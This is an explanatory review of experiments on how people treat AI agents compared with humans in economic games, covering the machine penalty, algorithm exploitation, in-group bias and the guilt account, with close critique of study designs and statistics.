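# Are people biased against AI agents? Evidence from polls and experiments

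## How researchers compare the treatment of AI agents and of humans

Bias against AI agents is a tendency to treat an AI agent worse than a human who behaves in the same way. Researchers in this field use "AI agent" for any computer system that makes choices affecting another party, from a script that repeats one fixed move to a language model such as ChatGPT. Psychologists, economists and sociologists have compared how people treat AI agents and humans since at least the early 2000s, often with economic games, in which volunteers make choices for small sums of real money. In many of these experiments, people share less with an AI agent than with a human, cooperate less with it and feel less guilt about taking advantage of it. In others, there is no difference. Researchers disagree about the reason, partly because they set up the comparison in different ways.

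The trust game illustrates this comparison. Two players who cannot talk to each other play once, for points. The first player can stop at once, in which case each gets 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between 70 points for each of them and 100 for herself with nothing for her partner. She knows that her partner gave up a safe 30 points in the hope that she would repay the trust. The experimenters have also told her whether her partner is another participant or AI software. The rules and stakes are the same in both cases.

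In *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021), each point was worth two US cents, so betrayal earned the second player an extra 60 cents and cost the partner $1.40. The American participants repaid a human partner far more often than an AI partner. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) found no reliable difference in Japan.

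### The games and what they measure

The first player's move in the trust game measures trust, and the second player's measures trustworthiness. Other games pick out other motives.

In the dictator game, one player receives a sum and decides how much of it to give to another, who cannot refuse. The game measures almost only generosity. In the ultimatum game, the recipient can refuse the offer, and then neither player gets anything. Offers therefore reflect both a sense of fairness and fear of refusal, while the smallest offer a recipient will accept shows how much unfairness that person tolerates. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) recorded both offers and smallest acceptable offers in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*.

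The prisoner's dilemma measures cooperation. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the version Karpus and colleagues used, each player got 70 points if both cooperated and 30 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 100 and the cooperator got nothing. A player always gets more points by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both get more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Researchers call any situation with this structure a social dilemma.

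In the stag hunt, players who both cooperated earned 100 points each. A player who chose the safe option earned 50 whatever the other player did, and one who cooperated alone earned nothing. Nobody could profit from betraying a cooperator, so the game measures coordination, meaning whether people will count on each other to make the move that is best for both.

The public goods game puts a whole group into a social dilemma. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) gave each of four players 100 tokens a round, multiplied whatever the players put into a common pot by 1.5, and split the result equally. A player who contributes *c* tokens to a pot that totals *C* ends the round with 100 − *c* + 1.5*C*/4. Each player ends with 150 tokens if everybody contributes everything and 100 if nobody contributes. But each contributed token returns only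 0.375 of a token to the person who gave it, so a player who contributes nothing while the other three give everything ends with 212.5, and those three get 112.5.

The choice of game limits the possible explanations for a gap between how people treat humans and AI agents. In the dictator game the AI makes no move, so someone who gives it less cannot be guarding against what it will do. Someone who defects on an AI in the prisoner's dilemma may be greedy or may expect the AI to defect. Karpus and colleagues therefore also asked participants to predict their partner's move and rate their confidence in the prediction. They included the stag hunt to test whether people defect on machines because they want to beat them. In that game, a player who takes the safe option against a cooperator earns less than she would by cooperating, but she finishes ahead, 50 to nothing. People who want to beat machines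 should therefore take the safe option.

### Cooperation, advice and moral authority

Public discussion tends to conflate several reactions to AI that have little in common except that people respond less favorably to a machine than to a person. One is the machine penalty, the drop in cooperation when people believe their partner is a machine and not a human. Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, treat it as conceptually separate from people's reluctance to use forecasting algorithms and from their objection to machines that make moral decisions on their own.

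Algorithm aversion is a preference for a human's advice or decision over an algorithm's, even when the algorithm does at least as well. Studies also find the opposite preference, algorithm appreciation. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reviews research suggesting that people favour an AI over a human only if they think it is more capable and see no need for personal treatment. These preferences concern the AI's competence, which is a separate matter from how people treat it. Ignoring a forecast does the algorithm no harm, whereas defecting in a game takes points from the other side. For example, a person may readily follow a navigation app and still cut in front of a driverless car.

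A person who objects morally to any program deciding who gets parole may still happily cooperate with a program in a game and take its advice on investments. An opinion about parole is therefore poor evidence of how the same person would play a trust game.

Part of the machine penalty is what Karpus and colleagues named "algorithm exploitation", which means taking advantage of a cooperative AI more readily than of an equally cooperative human. A player who defects on an AI because she expects it to defect contributes to the machine penalty, but she is not exploiting the AI. The second player in the trust game cannot defect for that reason, because she has already seen her partner cooperate.

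### Separating the label from the play

A low rate of cooperation with a machine may result from how the machine plays rather than from bias against machines. A program that answers one selfish move with ten rounds of retaliation will undermine cooperation, whatever its partners think of machines. Makovi and colleagues consider this a serious problem, especially in repeated games, where each move affects the next.

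A bot's skill can also hide people's bias against it. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues in which participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with either a human or a bot. The researchers told some participants in each group the truth about their partner and lied to others. The bots were better than humans at drawing out cooperation, but this advantage disappeared when participants learned that they were playing a bot. A researcher who had compared only declared bots with declared humans would have missed both the bots' skill and the drop in cooperation caused by the label.

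In a label-only comparison, the partner behaves identically and only the description, human or AI, changes. Researchers can approximate this in several ways. Karpus and colleagues first recorded how often humans cooperated in each role of each game, then programmed the AI to cooperate with the same probability. This method needs no deception and works well when the players meet only once. In longer games, matching the average cooperation rate is not enough, because people also react to the order and timing of a partner's moves.

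Mutzner and colleagues instead placed one bot in each group of four and told some groups it was a human and others it was an AI. In both cases, the bot followed one of the same three rules: contribute everything, contribute nothing, or match the group's previous average.

The reverse arrangement uses only human players and labels some of them as AI. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had groups of three people bargain over how to divide 12 points, and any two players could close a deal. The screen showed some players to their opponents as AI, and no player knew their own label. Makovi and colleagues likewise told some participants in a public goods game that their human partners were machines. If people labelled as AI do worse in these experiments, differences between how software and humans behave cannot be the cause.

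Even so, partners may not behave identically under the two labels. When four people all believe that the other three are machines, each may start by contributing a little less, then cut back further as the pot shrinks. The label caused the whole decline, but the final gap includes people's reactions to each other's lower contributions as well as any initial reluctance.

Some studies use a looser standard. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026), which pools the results of many experiments, included only experiments in which the human and the AI partner had the same task, role and level of performance, but it allowed differences in voice and appearance. In one of these experiments, participants gave a speech and then heard feedback from a robot or a human. Both followed the same script, and the human had practised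 matching the robot's pace. They still looked different, which could explain part of any difference in how participants responded.

How participants treat an AI may also depend on who gets the money. Software has no use for 70 points, so a participant who keeps 100 may reasonably think that nobody has lost anything, and it is hard to call that bias. Researchers have tried to address this problem in their experimental designs. Karpus and colleagues told some participants that the AI's earnings would go to the institution it represented. Dvorak and colleagues went further and had ChatGPT decide on behalf of a real participant, who received the payoff. In the bargaining experiment, Godazgar and colleagues described the AI to some groups as an independent agent and to others as a delegate for a human player.

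### What the deception costs

Presenting humans as machines, or a bot as a human, means lying to participants. Psychologists and sociologists accept this as standard practice if researchers tell participants the truth afterwards, but it violates the norms of experimental economics. Makovi and colleagues defend their own use of deception as unavoidable, but concede that participants may feel embarrassed to learn that the "machines" they played with were people.

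They also point out that deceiving participants can distort the results. People who take part in many online studies come to expect tricks, and may assume that a partner presented as human is really a program. If enough of them do, the human and AI conditions become harder to tell apart, and the measured gap in treatment shrinks.

When Godazgar and colleagues asked their participants after the last round, 204 of 2,227 (9.2%) said they had doubted that the players shown as AI really were AI. In the experiment of Mutzner and colleagues, 44 of 236 participants (18.6%) had doubted the description of their group. Such doubt mostly makes the measured gap between the treatment of AI and of humans smaller, so it is a stronger objection to experiments that found no gap than to those that found one. Mutzner and colleagues found no detectable effect of the label, and they reached the same conclusion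 when they repeated their analysis without the doubters.

### How to read an effect size

One experiment measures generosity in pounds, and another measures guilt on a seven-point scale. Researchers can't average these results directly, so they convert each one into an effect size, commonly Cohen's *d*. This is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary.

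In the bargaining experiment, for example, players with the AI label earned £0.725 a round on average in mixed groups, which was £0.154, or about 18%, less than the £0.879 earned by players with the human label. Individual players' earnings typically varied by about £0.35 around the average. Dividing the £0.154 gap by £0.35 gives the *d* of 0.44 that Godazgar and colleagues report. If earnings in both groups followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen player with the human label would earn more than a randomly chosen player with the AI label about 62 times in 100, and less about 38 times. With no gap, each would earn more 50 times in 100.

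Zhou and colleagues use Hedges' *g*, a version of *d* corrected for small samples, where *d* runs slightly too high. Some of the experiments they pooled were very small, one with only eight participants. The correction is about 4% for an experiment with twenty people and hardly matters for one with several hundred. They treat 0.1 as negligible, 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large, and the value is negative when the AI scores lower than the human. The bargaining gap is −0.44, a little short of medium. These labels are rules of thumb, and the same 15 pence would produce a much larger effect size in a game where everybody earned nearly the same amount.

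A small experiment can easily miss a real gap, so a result of "no significant difference" doesn't show that there is none. Mutzner and colleagues therefore tested whether they could rule out a gap of a given size, and concluded that any effect of the label was smaller than 5 tokens out of 100, roughly a quarter of the spread between individuals. They added this test after registering their plan. The result is decent evidence against a medium-sized gap in their setting, but a gap just below the threshold for "small" could still exist.

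### Four explanations for the gap

A label-only comparison can show that the word "AI" changes how people behave, but not why. Godazgar and colleagues acknowledge that their players may have expected an AI to bargain differently, given it a lower moral standing, or both. An older research tradition would predict no gap between the treatment of AI agents and of humans. Yasseri and colleagues describe experiments from the 1990s in which people applied norms of politeness and reciprocity to computers, even though they knew they were dealing with computers. Those who think the gap is real explain it in four ways.

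People may treat humans better than AI agents simply because humans belong to their own group, which is called in-group bias. If this explains the gap in treatment, the gap should shrink when a human and an AI agent are on the same team.

People may feel no guilt towards a machine. If so, we would expect them to exploit an AI even when they fully expect it to cooperate, but to treat it much like a human in games where betrayal brings no profit, such as the stag hunt.

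People may treat AI agents and humans differently because they expect them to behave differently. If so, the gap in treatment should follow people's predictions about the AI's behaviour. It should disappear in the dictator game and for the second player in the trust game, because the other player has no move left to predict.

Alternatively, the difference may depend on the situation. The same people would then show a gap in some settings but not in others, depending on whether the players meet more than once, can talk, and can see who did what. *Playing Against the Machine* describes the machine penalty as clearest in one-shot games without communication.

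## The view that people favour humans as their own group

People favour members of their own group even when the grouping means almost nothing. The social psychologist Henri Tajfel demonstrated this around 1970 with the minimal group experiment, which sorts people on a trivial basis, such as whether they prefer paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, how many dots they guess are on a screen, or the result of a coin toss. Participants then divide points or money between two anonymous people, one from each group. They keep none of it, never meet either person and expect no favour in return. Participants often still give more to the person from their own group, according to *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026), which examines similar bias in language models.

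Tajfel and John Turner explained such results with social identity theory, which holds that people sort others into groups, identify with some of those groups (their in-groups) and favour their members over outsiders (the out-group). A boundary that people notice is enough to produce this favouritism, even without a history of conflict or any material gain. The boundary between humans and machines is surely as noticeable as the one between admirers of two painters.

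De Melo, Carnevale and Gratch (2014) make the fullest attempt to extend the theory to machines in *Social Categorization and Cooperation between Humans and Computers*. They argue that people treat "human" as a social group and exclude computers from it, because computers seem less able to plan and act and much less able to feel. In their first experiment, 47 online participants played the dictator game with computer programs and with what they believed were other people. Participants had 20 lottery tickets to share in each game, and on average they gave 32.6% to a human and 15.4% to a program, a gap about as large as the spread between individuals.

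That gap is weak evidence for in-group bias, however, because the researchers told participants that nobody would get the prize if a program won the lottery. Giving a ticket to a program therefore reduced the giver's own chance of winning and benefited no one.

Other explanations also predict that people favour humans over AI agents. The in-group view more specifically predicts that this gap shrinks when a person and an AI agent both belong to some other group, such as a team or a nationality.

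### Liking for humans or dislike of AI

A preference for one's own group can come from warmth towards insiders or hostility towards outsiders. Zhang and Gosline (2023), in *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, argued that people's preference for human work comes from warmth towards humans. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 and ten professional writers at a consulting firm to write short advertisements for five products and messages for five campaigns, such as one for recycling. Some texts were written by humans alone, some by AI alone, and some by both. Then 1,203 people rated the texts. Some raters knew how each text was produced, while others were told nothing about humans or AI.

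The uninformed raters provide a neutral baseline, which an experiment that labels every text "human" or "AI" lacks. They preferred the AI's texts to the professionals', by 5.29 to 4.93 on a seven-point satisfaction scale. Telling raters that a human expert had written a text raised their satisfaction with it by 0.09 points and the amount they would pay for it by about 20%. Telling them that an AI had written a text made no reliable difference to either measure. Informed raters still preferred the AI's texts, but by a smaller margin.

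Zhang and Gosline also checked whether the writers' credentials explained the higher ratings for human texts. They told a third set of raters at the start that the texts came from leading professionals, a state-of-the-art AI or both, but not who had written which. These raters did not rate the human texts more highly. Ratings rose only when raters knew that a particular text was by a human.

The evidence that the AI label does no harm is weaker than the paper's title implies. The estimated effect of the label was a 0.05-point drop in satisfaction, but the uncertainty is large enough that the penalty could be as big as the human bonus. On one measure, persuasiveness, raters scored the AI's campaign messages lower when they knew the source (4.88 against 5.07). Rating an advertisement is also a judgement of quality, and a person could prefer human writing and still share money equally with a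 human and an AI.

In the bargaining experiment by Godazgar and colleagues, warmth towards humans is almost impossible to tell apart from hostility towards AI, because one player's gain is another's loss. The results do fit the in-group view, however. Players labelled human earned £0.223 a round more than players labelled AI when two of the three players had the human label, and £0.117 more when only one did. In-group bias would produce a larger gap when there are two "humans", because they can close a deal without the "AI". Resentment of the odd one out cannot explain the pattern, since a lone "human" still earned more than the "AIs" did.

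The opening offers also fit this view. Players facing one opponent of each kind offered the human about 3.3 points and the AI about 2.4. Players who were themselves labelled as AI without knowing it offered 3.2 and 2.6. They presumably thought of themselves as human, so the in-group view predicts that they too would favour humans. But people who merely expected an AI to accept less would have made similar offers.

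### When an AI agent shares a group with people

De Melo, Carnevale and Gratch tested the more specific prediction by giving machines a second group membership, ethnicity. In their second experiment, 184 participants at a business school played the dictator game with a program or a supposed human. Each partner had a virtual face of the participant's own ethnicity or a different one. Participants gave 20.6% of their tickets to humans and 15.4% to programs. They gave 23.3% to partners with a face of their own ethnicity and 12.8% to the others, so the gap between humans and programs was about half the gap for ethnicity. The two effects appeared to add up, with no sign that ethnicity mattered less for programs. De Melo and colleagues concluded that "human" works like any other social category.

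In their third experiment, each of 116 participants had 30 lottery tickets and belonged to a group of three within a set of six players. A ticket that a player kept remained one ticket. A ticket in the group account grew to 2.5 and was split among the three group members (0.83 each), while a ticket in the common account grew to 4 and was split among all six players (0.67 each). Moving a ticket from the common account to the group account therefore gave each group member about 0.17 more and each outsider 0.67 less. The researchers measured in-group bias as the share of tickets in the group account minus the share in the common account.

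| Participant's teammates | Players in the other group | In-group bias (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | Humans | 12.6 |
| AI agents | AI agents | 14.3 |
| Humans | AI agents | 7.8 |
| AI agents | Humans | 0.7 |

Participants favoured AI teammates over other AI agents as much as they favoured human teammates over other humans. When their teammates were AI agents and the outsiders were human, they favoured neither group. De Melo and colleagues had predicted this because they expected loyalty to the team and loyalty to humans to cancel out.

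But they had also expected the strongest bias when participants had human teammates and faced AI outsiders, because loyalty to the team and loyalty to humans would then favour the same people. The bias in that condition was 7.8 points, less than when everybody was human. With about 30 people in each condition, the difference may be due to chance. If it is not, people favoured their own team less when AI agents were present, whether as teammates or as outsiders, which the in-group view does not predict. The measure also partly reflects self-interest, since the group account paid the participant more than the common account did.

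A fourth experiment, with 47 participants, tested whether people could be made to favour machines over humans. The teammates were always AI agents with faces of the participant's own ethnicity. Participants clearly preferred these teammates when the human outsiders had a different ethnicity, though this result comes from only 24 people. They showed no preference when the outsiders shared their ethnicity.

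*Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* (de Melo, Terada and Santos, 2019) reports a much larger experiment, which tested whether a shared culture could have the same effect. In it, 945 people in the United States and Japan played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Every partner was a program that defected first and then copied the participant's previous move. The researchers varied whether they described the partner as a human or a machine, whether its face looked typical of the participant's country or of the other one, and which emotions the face showed.

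When their partner's face was from the other country, participants cooperated with supposed humans in 41.2% of rounds and with machines in 34.5%, an effect size of about −0.2. When the face was from their own country, they cooperated equally with both. De Melo and colleagues concluded that a shared culture offsets the disadvantage of being a machine.

When partners showed no emotion, participants tended to cooperate more with humans from the other country than with humans from their own. The researchers suggest that participants were overcompensating to avoid seeming racist. If so, part of the gap came from unusual kindness to foreign humans rather than coldness towards foreign machines. An in-group bias strong enough to make people exclude machines should not have led them to favour foreigners over compatriots.

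When partners smiled after both players had cooperated and looked regretful after exploiting the participant, there was no reliable gap between humans and machines, even when the face was foreign. De Melo and colleagues argue that people use group membership as a rough guide to who will cooperate, and drop it once they have better information. If so, group membership matters only because it affects what people expect, and the in-group view becomes a version of the view that people act on their expectations. The minimal group experiments are important because the recipient does nothing, so there is no behaviour to expect.

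There are also statistical reasons for caution about these studies. The human advantage in the ethnicity experiment, the pattern across teams, the preference for AI teammates and the overall gap with foreign faces all had *p* values between 0.042 and 0.045, just below the usual 0.05 cut-off for statistical significance. A real effect studied with enough people would normally produce at least some much smaller values. De Melo and colleagues also separately compared several conditions with zero, or separately analysed same-culture and different-culture pairs. A significant result in one half of the data and a non-significant result in the other do not show that the halves differ.

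This problem is most serious in another study of emotional displays, *People's Biased Decisions to Trust and Cooperate with Agents that Express Emotions*, by de Melo, Carnevale and Gratch. Participants played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a program with a face, which the researchers presented as either a computer agent or another person's avatar. The program's moves and expressions followed the same rules under both descriptions. Participants cooperated 73% of the time with supposed humans who had friendly expressions and 55% of the time with those who had competitive expressions. For declared agents, the figures were 64% and 54%. The difference between friendly and competitive expressions was significant for supposed humans but not for agents, and the researchers took this as confirmation of a bias against agents. However, the direct tests found no reliable difference between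 supposed humans and agents, either in cooperation or in how much expressions mattered. The experiment therefore did not demonstrate a bias, though with only 84 people in the analysis it could easily have missed a modest one.

Two later studies suggest that people do apply social categories to AI agents. *Social identity in trusting artificial intelligence agents* (Sun, Xu and Xu, 2024) reports trust games run in a Chinese laboratory and online in the United States, with 160 participants each. The games varied whether the AI belonged to the participant's in-group and whether it was humanlike. In both countries, participants trusted in-group AI more than out-group AI, and humanlike AI more than AI that was not humanlike. The results support the claim that people can accept a machine as a member of their group, but they cannot show whether people trust humans more than AI, because all four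 conditions involved an AI.

*AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2025) reports an experiment in which 402 people in the United Kingdom each played one-shot prisoner's dilemmas with partners labelled as human or AI, and as male, female, non-binary or without a gender. The partners' moves were random. Participants cooperated with humans 50.7% of the time and with AI agents 47.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. The gender label had a much larger effect. Participants cooperated with partners labelled female 58.6% of the time and with those labelled male 39.7%. They cooperated more with female than male partners whether the partner was labelled human or AI.

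The men's choices contradict the in-group view. Men cooperated with female human partners 54% of the time and with male ones 40%. With AI partners, the figures were 48% for female and 36% for male. If men had been favouring their own group, they would have cooperated more with male partners. People probably applied a stereotype about how men and women behave to the AI. In about 82% of defections against male partners, the participant had predicted that the partner would defect too.

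According to the paper's summary, participants distrusted male AI agents more than male humans, but in the detailed results they defected out of distrust most often against male humans. Participants had expected their partner to cooperate in 41% of defections against an AI, clearly more than the 30% against a human. This difference is more relevant to the idea that people feel no guilt towards machines.

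### Agreement on a dot count

*Comparing discriminatory behavior against AI and humans* (Zhuang, Deschrijver and colleagues, 2025) came closest to repeating Tajfel's experiments with an AI. The researchers recruited 500 Americans online, showed them a cloud of dots for a second and a half, and asked whether it contained more or fewer dots than a reference number. Participants didn't know that the reference number was always the correct count, so neither answer was right. The researchers then told each participant that they would be paired with one earlier player. This player was invented, and was described as either a human or an AI agent depending on the condition.

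Participants next decided how many points this player should get if it had made the same judgement as they had, and how many if it had made the opposite one. The points would supposedly be converted into money for that player. Participants got nothing from the decision.

They made these choices with a tool from Tajfel's research, a set of tables in which each option pairs one payment for agreement with another for disagreement. The tables make participants choose between different aims. A participant who wants equal treatment might choose 12 points in either case. One who wants to reward agreement might choose 14 points for agreement and 8 for disagreement. A third, who cares most about the gap between the two payments, might choose 9 and 1, even though the agreeing player then gets less than under the other two options. (These numbers are illustrative.) From the choices, Zhuang and colleagues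 calculated three "pull scores", which run from −12 for always favouring disagreement to 12 for always favouring agreement, with 0 for no preference.

People rewarded an AI for agreeing with them. The average favouritism score was 3.04 when favouring the agreeing player meant giving up equal treatment, and 3.46 when it meant giving up the largest total payout. The score was only 1.26 for the harshest strategy, which gave the agreeing player less in order to widen the gap between the players. All three scores were reliably above zero for both AI and human partners.

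The researchers had predicted that people would discriminate more against an AI that disagreed with them than against a human who did, but they found no such difference. The estimated effect of the partner being an AI was 0.047 points, with a 95% interval from −0.52 to 0.606. Both ends of that interval are less than a fifth of the spread between individuals on any of the three scores, so this is good evidence that any difference is very small. Participants' trust in AI and familiarity with it did not predict their scores either.

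The researchers alternated the AI and human conditions by day instead of assigning each person at random, so differences between people who signed up on different days could have affected the comparison. Another flaw is that participants had little reason to think about what their partner was. The instructions differed only in the words "human" and "AI agent", and did not make clear what an AI would do with money. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that people may have relied on ordinary social habits.

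The main limit is that pull scores measure how strongly participants favour agreement, not whether they give more to humans than to AI agents. Suppose that a participant would give a human 14 points for agreeing and 10 for disagreeing, but an AI only 8 and 4. She gives each of them 4 points more for agreeing, and her pull scores would not show that the human always gets 6 points more than the AI. The experiment therefore shows that people's preference for those who agree with them extends to AI agents, but not whether they prefer humans overall. No participant had to choose between a human and an AI.

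The results also raise doubts about social identity theory itself. Zhuang and colleagues did not sort anyone into groups. They used the method of an earlier study by Deschrijver and Ramsey, which found that people discriminate against a single individual who merely made a different choice. If a difference of opinion is enough to produce the behaviour that Tajfel observed, group loyalty may not be its cause, whether the target is a human or a machine.

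### Separating shared groups from being human

An experiment that measured both preferences would have to vary whether a partner is human and whether it belongs to the participant's group, then compare how much each partner receives. Chen, Shan and Yang (2026) registered such a design, *An Identity Approach to Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence*, with the American Economic Association in January 2026. They planned to recruit 600 people to act as employers and divide tasks between two workers. The groups would be Democrats and Republicans for half of the employers, and people who prefer Klee's paintings and people who prefer Kandinsky's for the other half.

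The researchers would assign the AI workers to groups in a similar way. The "Democrat AI" and "Republican AI" would be the models that political scientists had rated as leaning furthest towards each party. For the painters, the researchers would ask several models which painter they preferred.

Each employer would complete four sessions. The first worker is always a human from the employer's own group, and only the second worker changes. The results in the last column of the table are invented to make the comparisons easier to follow.

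| Session | Second worker | Second worker's share of tasks (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | In-group human | 50% |
| Treatment 1 | Out-group human | 40% |
| Treatment 2 | In-group AI | 42% |
| Treatment 3 | Out-group AI | 32% |

The effect of group membership among humans is the difference between the control session and treatment 1, which is 10 points here. Among AI workers, it is the difference between treatments 2 and 3, which is also 10 points. If employers ignored an AI's politics, the out-group AI would also get 42%, and this difference would be zero. Zhuang and colleagues in effect compared the two differences and found them equal.

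The effect of being human is the difference between the control session and treatment 2, because the second worker belongs to the employer's group in both. In the invented results, it is 8 points. The difference between treatment 1 and treatment 3 gives the same comparison for outsiders. The simplest form of the in-group view predicts that the disadvantages of being an AI and being an outsider add up, as they do here and as they seemed to in the ethnicity experiment. If a shared party or painter made people accept an AI fully, the AI's share in treatment 2 would rise to 50%.

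Each session has 22 rounds, in which the workers bring in different amounts per task. If a human earns the employer 8 tokens per task and an AI earns 10, she gives up 2 tokens on every task she assigns to the human. The researchers can then estimate how much profit employers will give up for a worker of their own kind. Because the employer knows what each worker will bring in, doubts about the AI's ability should matter less than in ordinary hiring.

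A clear preference for the in-group human over the in-group AI would not settle whether people favour humans as their own group. Chen and colleagues plan to carry out one randomly chosen decision by recruiting real people or running real models to do the tasks, so an employer may want a person to have the work because a person can use the income, without feeling any loyalty to humans as a group. The study's registry entry gives an end date of 31 December 2026 and lists no results.

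## The view that people exploit AI because it costs them no guilt

Many people treat strangers honestly partly because they would feel guilty about cheating them. According to the guilt account, people feel little or no guilt about exploiting a machine. They may therefore trust an AI agent to cooperate as much as they would trust a human, and then take advantage of it. The claim goes back at least to *People Don't Feel Guilty About Exploiting Machines* by de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2016), and the 2026 review by Yasseri and colleagues still reported it.

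### People trusted the AI and then exploited it

Karpus and colleagues (2021) tested whether people cooperate less with machines because they distrust them or because they are more willing to exploit them. The researchers ran nine experiments with 1,975 Americans from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each participant played one game once, for a bonus of up to $2.

The first four experiments, in early 2019, used the trust game, the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and Chicken. In Chicken, each player gets 70 points if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 100 and the cooperator gets 20. A player who expects her partner to defect should cooperate and take the 20 points, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma she should defect. If people cooperated less with AI than with humans only because they distrusted it, they should have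 cooperated more with AI in Chicken.

| Game and role | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 56% | 55% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust game, second player | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

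Participants expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from humans, and none of the differences was statistically significant. But they cooperated less with the AI in both the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, even when they had predicted that their partner would cooperate. Among participants who made that prediction, 71% cooperated with a human and 54% with an AI in the prisoner's dilemma. In Chicken, the figures were 73% and 57%.

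The clearest evidence comes from the second player in the trust game. Someone who defects in the prisoner's dilemma may be trying to avoid ending up with nothing. The second player in the trust game doesn't face that risk, whatever she predicted earlier, because her partner has already cooperated and has no further move. All she gains by defecting is 30 points.

The gaps in the other two games are less certain. Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests, which detect a difference only in the predicted direction, and found *p* values of 0.028 for the prisoner's dilemma and 0.025 for Chicken. Two-sided tests would roughly double both values, putting them at or just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The gap for second players in the trust game is far too large for the choice of test to matter.

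In the stag hunt, where betraying a cooperator brings no profit, the overall gap in cooperation between human and AI partners was small and could be due to chance. Participants therefore did not seem to defect against machines just to beat them. Still, when asked to explain their choice, those who had cooperated with an AI more often cited their own interests, while those who had cooperated with a human more often cited the interests of both players.

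Four further experiments, with 636 participants, tested whether the description of the AI mattered. The original instructions said that developers were designing the AI to respond to the outcomes of its decisions much as humans do. The researchers left this out for half of the participants and told the other half that the AI's earnings would go to the institution it represented. Both groups still exploited the AI in the trust game. In Chicken, participants cooperated more than before, which the researchers attributed partly to weaker exploitation and partly to greater caution and cooperativeness during the COVID-19 pandemic.

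The trust game is an imperfect test of ingratitude. The first player may cooperate out of self-interest, preferring 70 points to 30, so a second player who betrays her is not necessarily repaying kindness with harm. For the ninth experiment, Karpus and colleagues designed a "Reciprocity" game in which the partner's cooperation could only be an act of kindness.

The first player in this game can stop or pass the decision to her partner, who can then stop or pass it back. Passing it back can't earn the partner more than stopping would, and may leave the partner with nothing. The first player then chooses between $1 for each of them and $2 for herself alone. If she passed the decision at the start, she must have hoped that her partner would be kind enough to pass it back, and she can now repay or exploit that kindness.

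At the start, 91% of participants with an AI partner and 86% of those with a human partner passed the decision on. When the partner passed it back, 43% shared equally with a human, but only 22% did so with an AI. Those who kept everything reported much less guilt if their partner was an AI. Each condition had only about 50 people, but this time the researchers had registered their plan in advance.

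### The comparison with Japan

For a 2025 paper, Karpus and colleagues recruited 600 people in Japan to play the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma. They translated the original instructions into Japanese, offered similar stakes and compared the results with those of the 604 Americans who had played the same games in 2019.

In the trust game, Japanese second players cooperated with 56% of AI partners and 66% of human partners, while American second players cooperated with 34% and 75%. In the prisoner's dilemma, Japanese participants cooperated with 42% of AI partners and 41% of human partners, while Americans cooperated with 36% and 49%. Greater trust in AI does not explain why Japanese participants exploited it less, because 70% of Japanese second players had expected the AI to cooperate, compared with 83% of American second players.

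The paper's abstract describes algorithm exploitation as "absent in Japan", but the data support only the claim that it is less common there. When the researchers pooled second players in the trust game with participants who expected cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, 61% of the Japanese cooperated with an AI and 69% with a human. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting a gap of that size. The difference between the two countries was statistically reliable in the trust game but not in the prisoner's dilemma.

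After each game, participants rated their feelings on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 6 ("very"). Americans who had exploited an AI rated their guilt 0.7 on average, compared with 1.5 for those who had exploited a human. Japanese participants rated their guilt 2.5 on average after exploiting an AI, and felt similarly guilty after exploiting a human. They also reported more anger and disappointment, and less happiness, than the Americans did after exploiting an AI.

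Karpus and colleagues suggest that guilt may hold Japanese people back from exploiting AI. They cite a study in which people in Japan were more likely than Americans to believe that robots can feel fear, pleasure and pain. They also consider that Japanese participants may instead worry more about their reputation, even in front of a machine, or may more readily imagine a person who gains or loses from the AI's performance.

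The American data are from before the pandemic, and the Japanese data are from June to August 2021. If the pandemic made people more cooperative, as Karpus and colleagues had suggested for Chicken, it could explain part of the difference between the countries, but probably not most of it. Americans tested in 2020 still exploited the AI in the trust game.

Both datasets also predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022. Few participants would have held a fluent conversation with an AI, and they learned what their partner was from only a few sentences of description. People who now talk to chatbots every day may feel either more or less guilt towards an AI than these participants did.

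*LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports a newer experiment with language models. Participants exchanged messages with a new partner in each of ten rounds and knew whether the partner was a human or a machine. They cooperated less with agents programmed to be cooperative than with humans, as the guilt account predicts, but they cooperated about as much with agents programmed to be fair as with humans. A general lack of guilt towards machines can't explain both results, because the fair agents were machines too.

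### Does guilt cause the difference?

Karpus and colleagues stress that their evidence on guilt is only correlational. Participants rated their feelings after making their choice and seeing the result. Someone who had kept the money might have persuaded herself afterwards that there was nothing to feel bad about, in which case low guilt would be a result of exploiting the AI rather than the reason for it.

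The ratings also come only from people who exploited their partner. Among American second players, a quarter betrayed a human and two thirds betrayed an AI. Those most prone to guilt presumably repaid the human, so they never rated their guilt about a betrayal. An average American would probably have felt worse about betraying a human than the rating of 1.5 suggests, so the real gap in guilt may be larger than the measured one.

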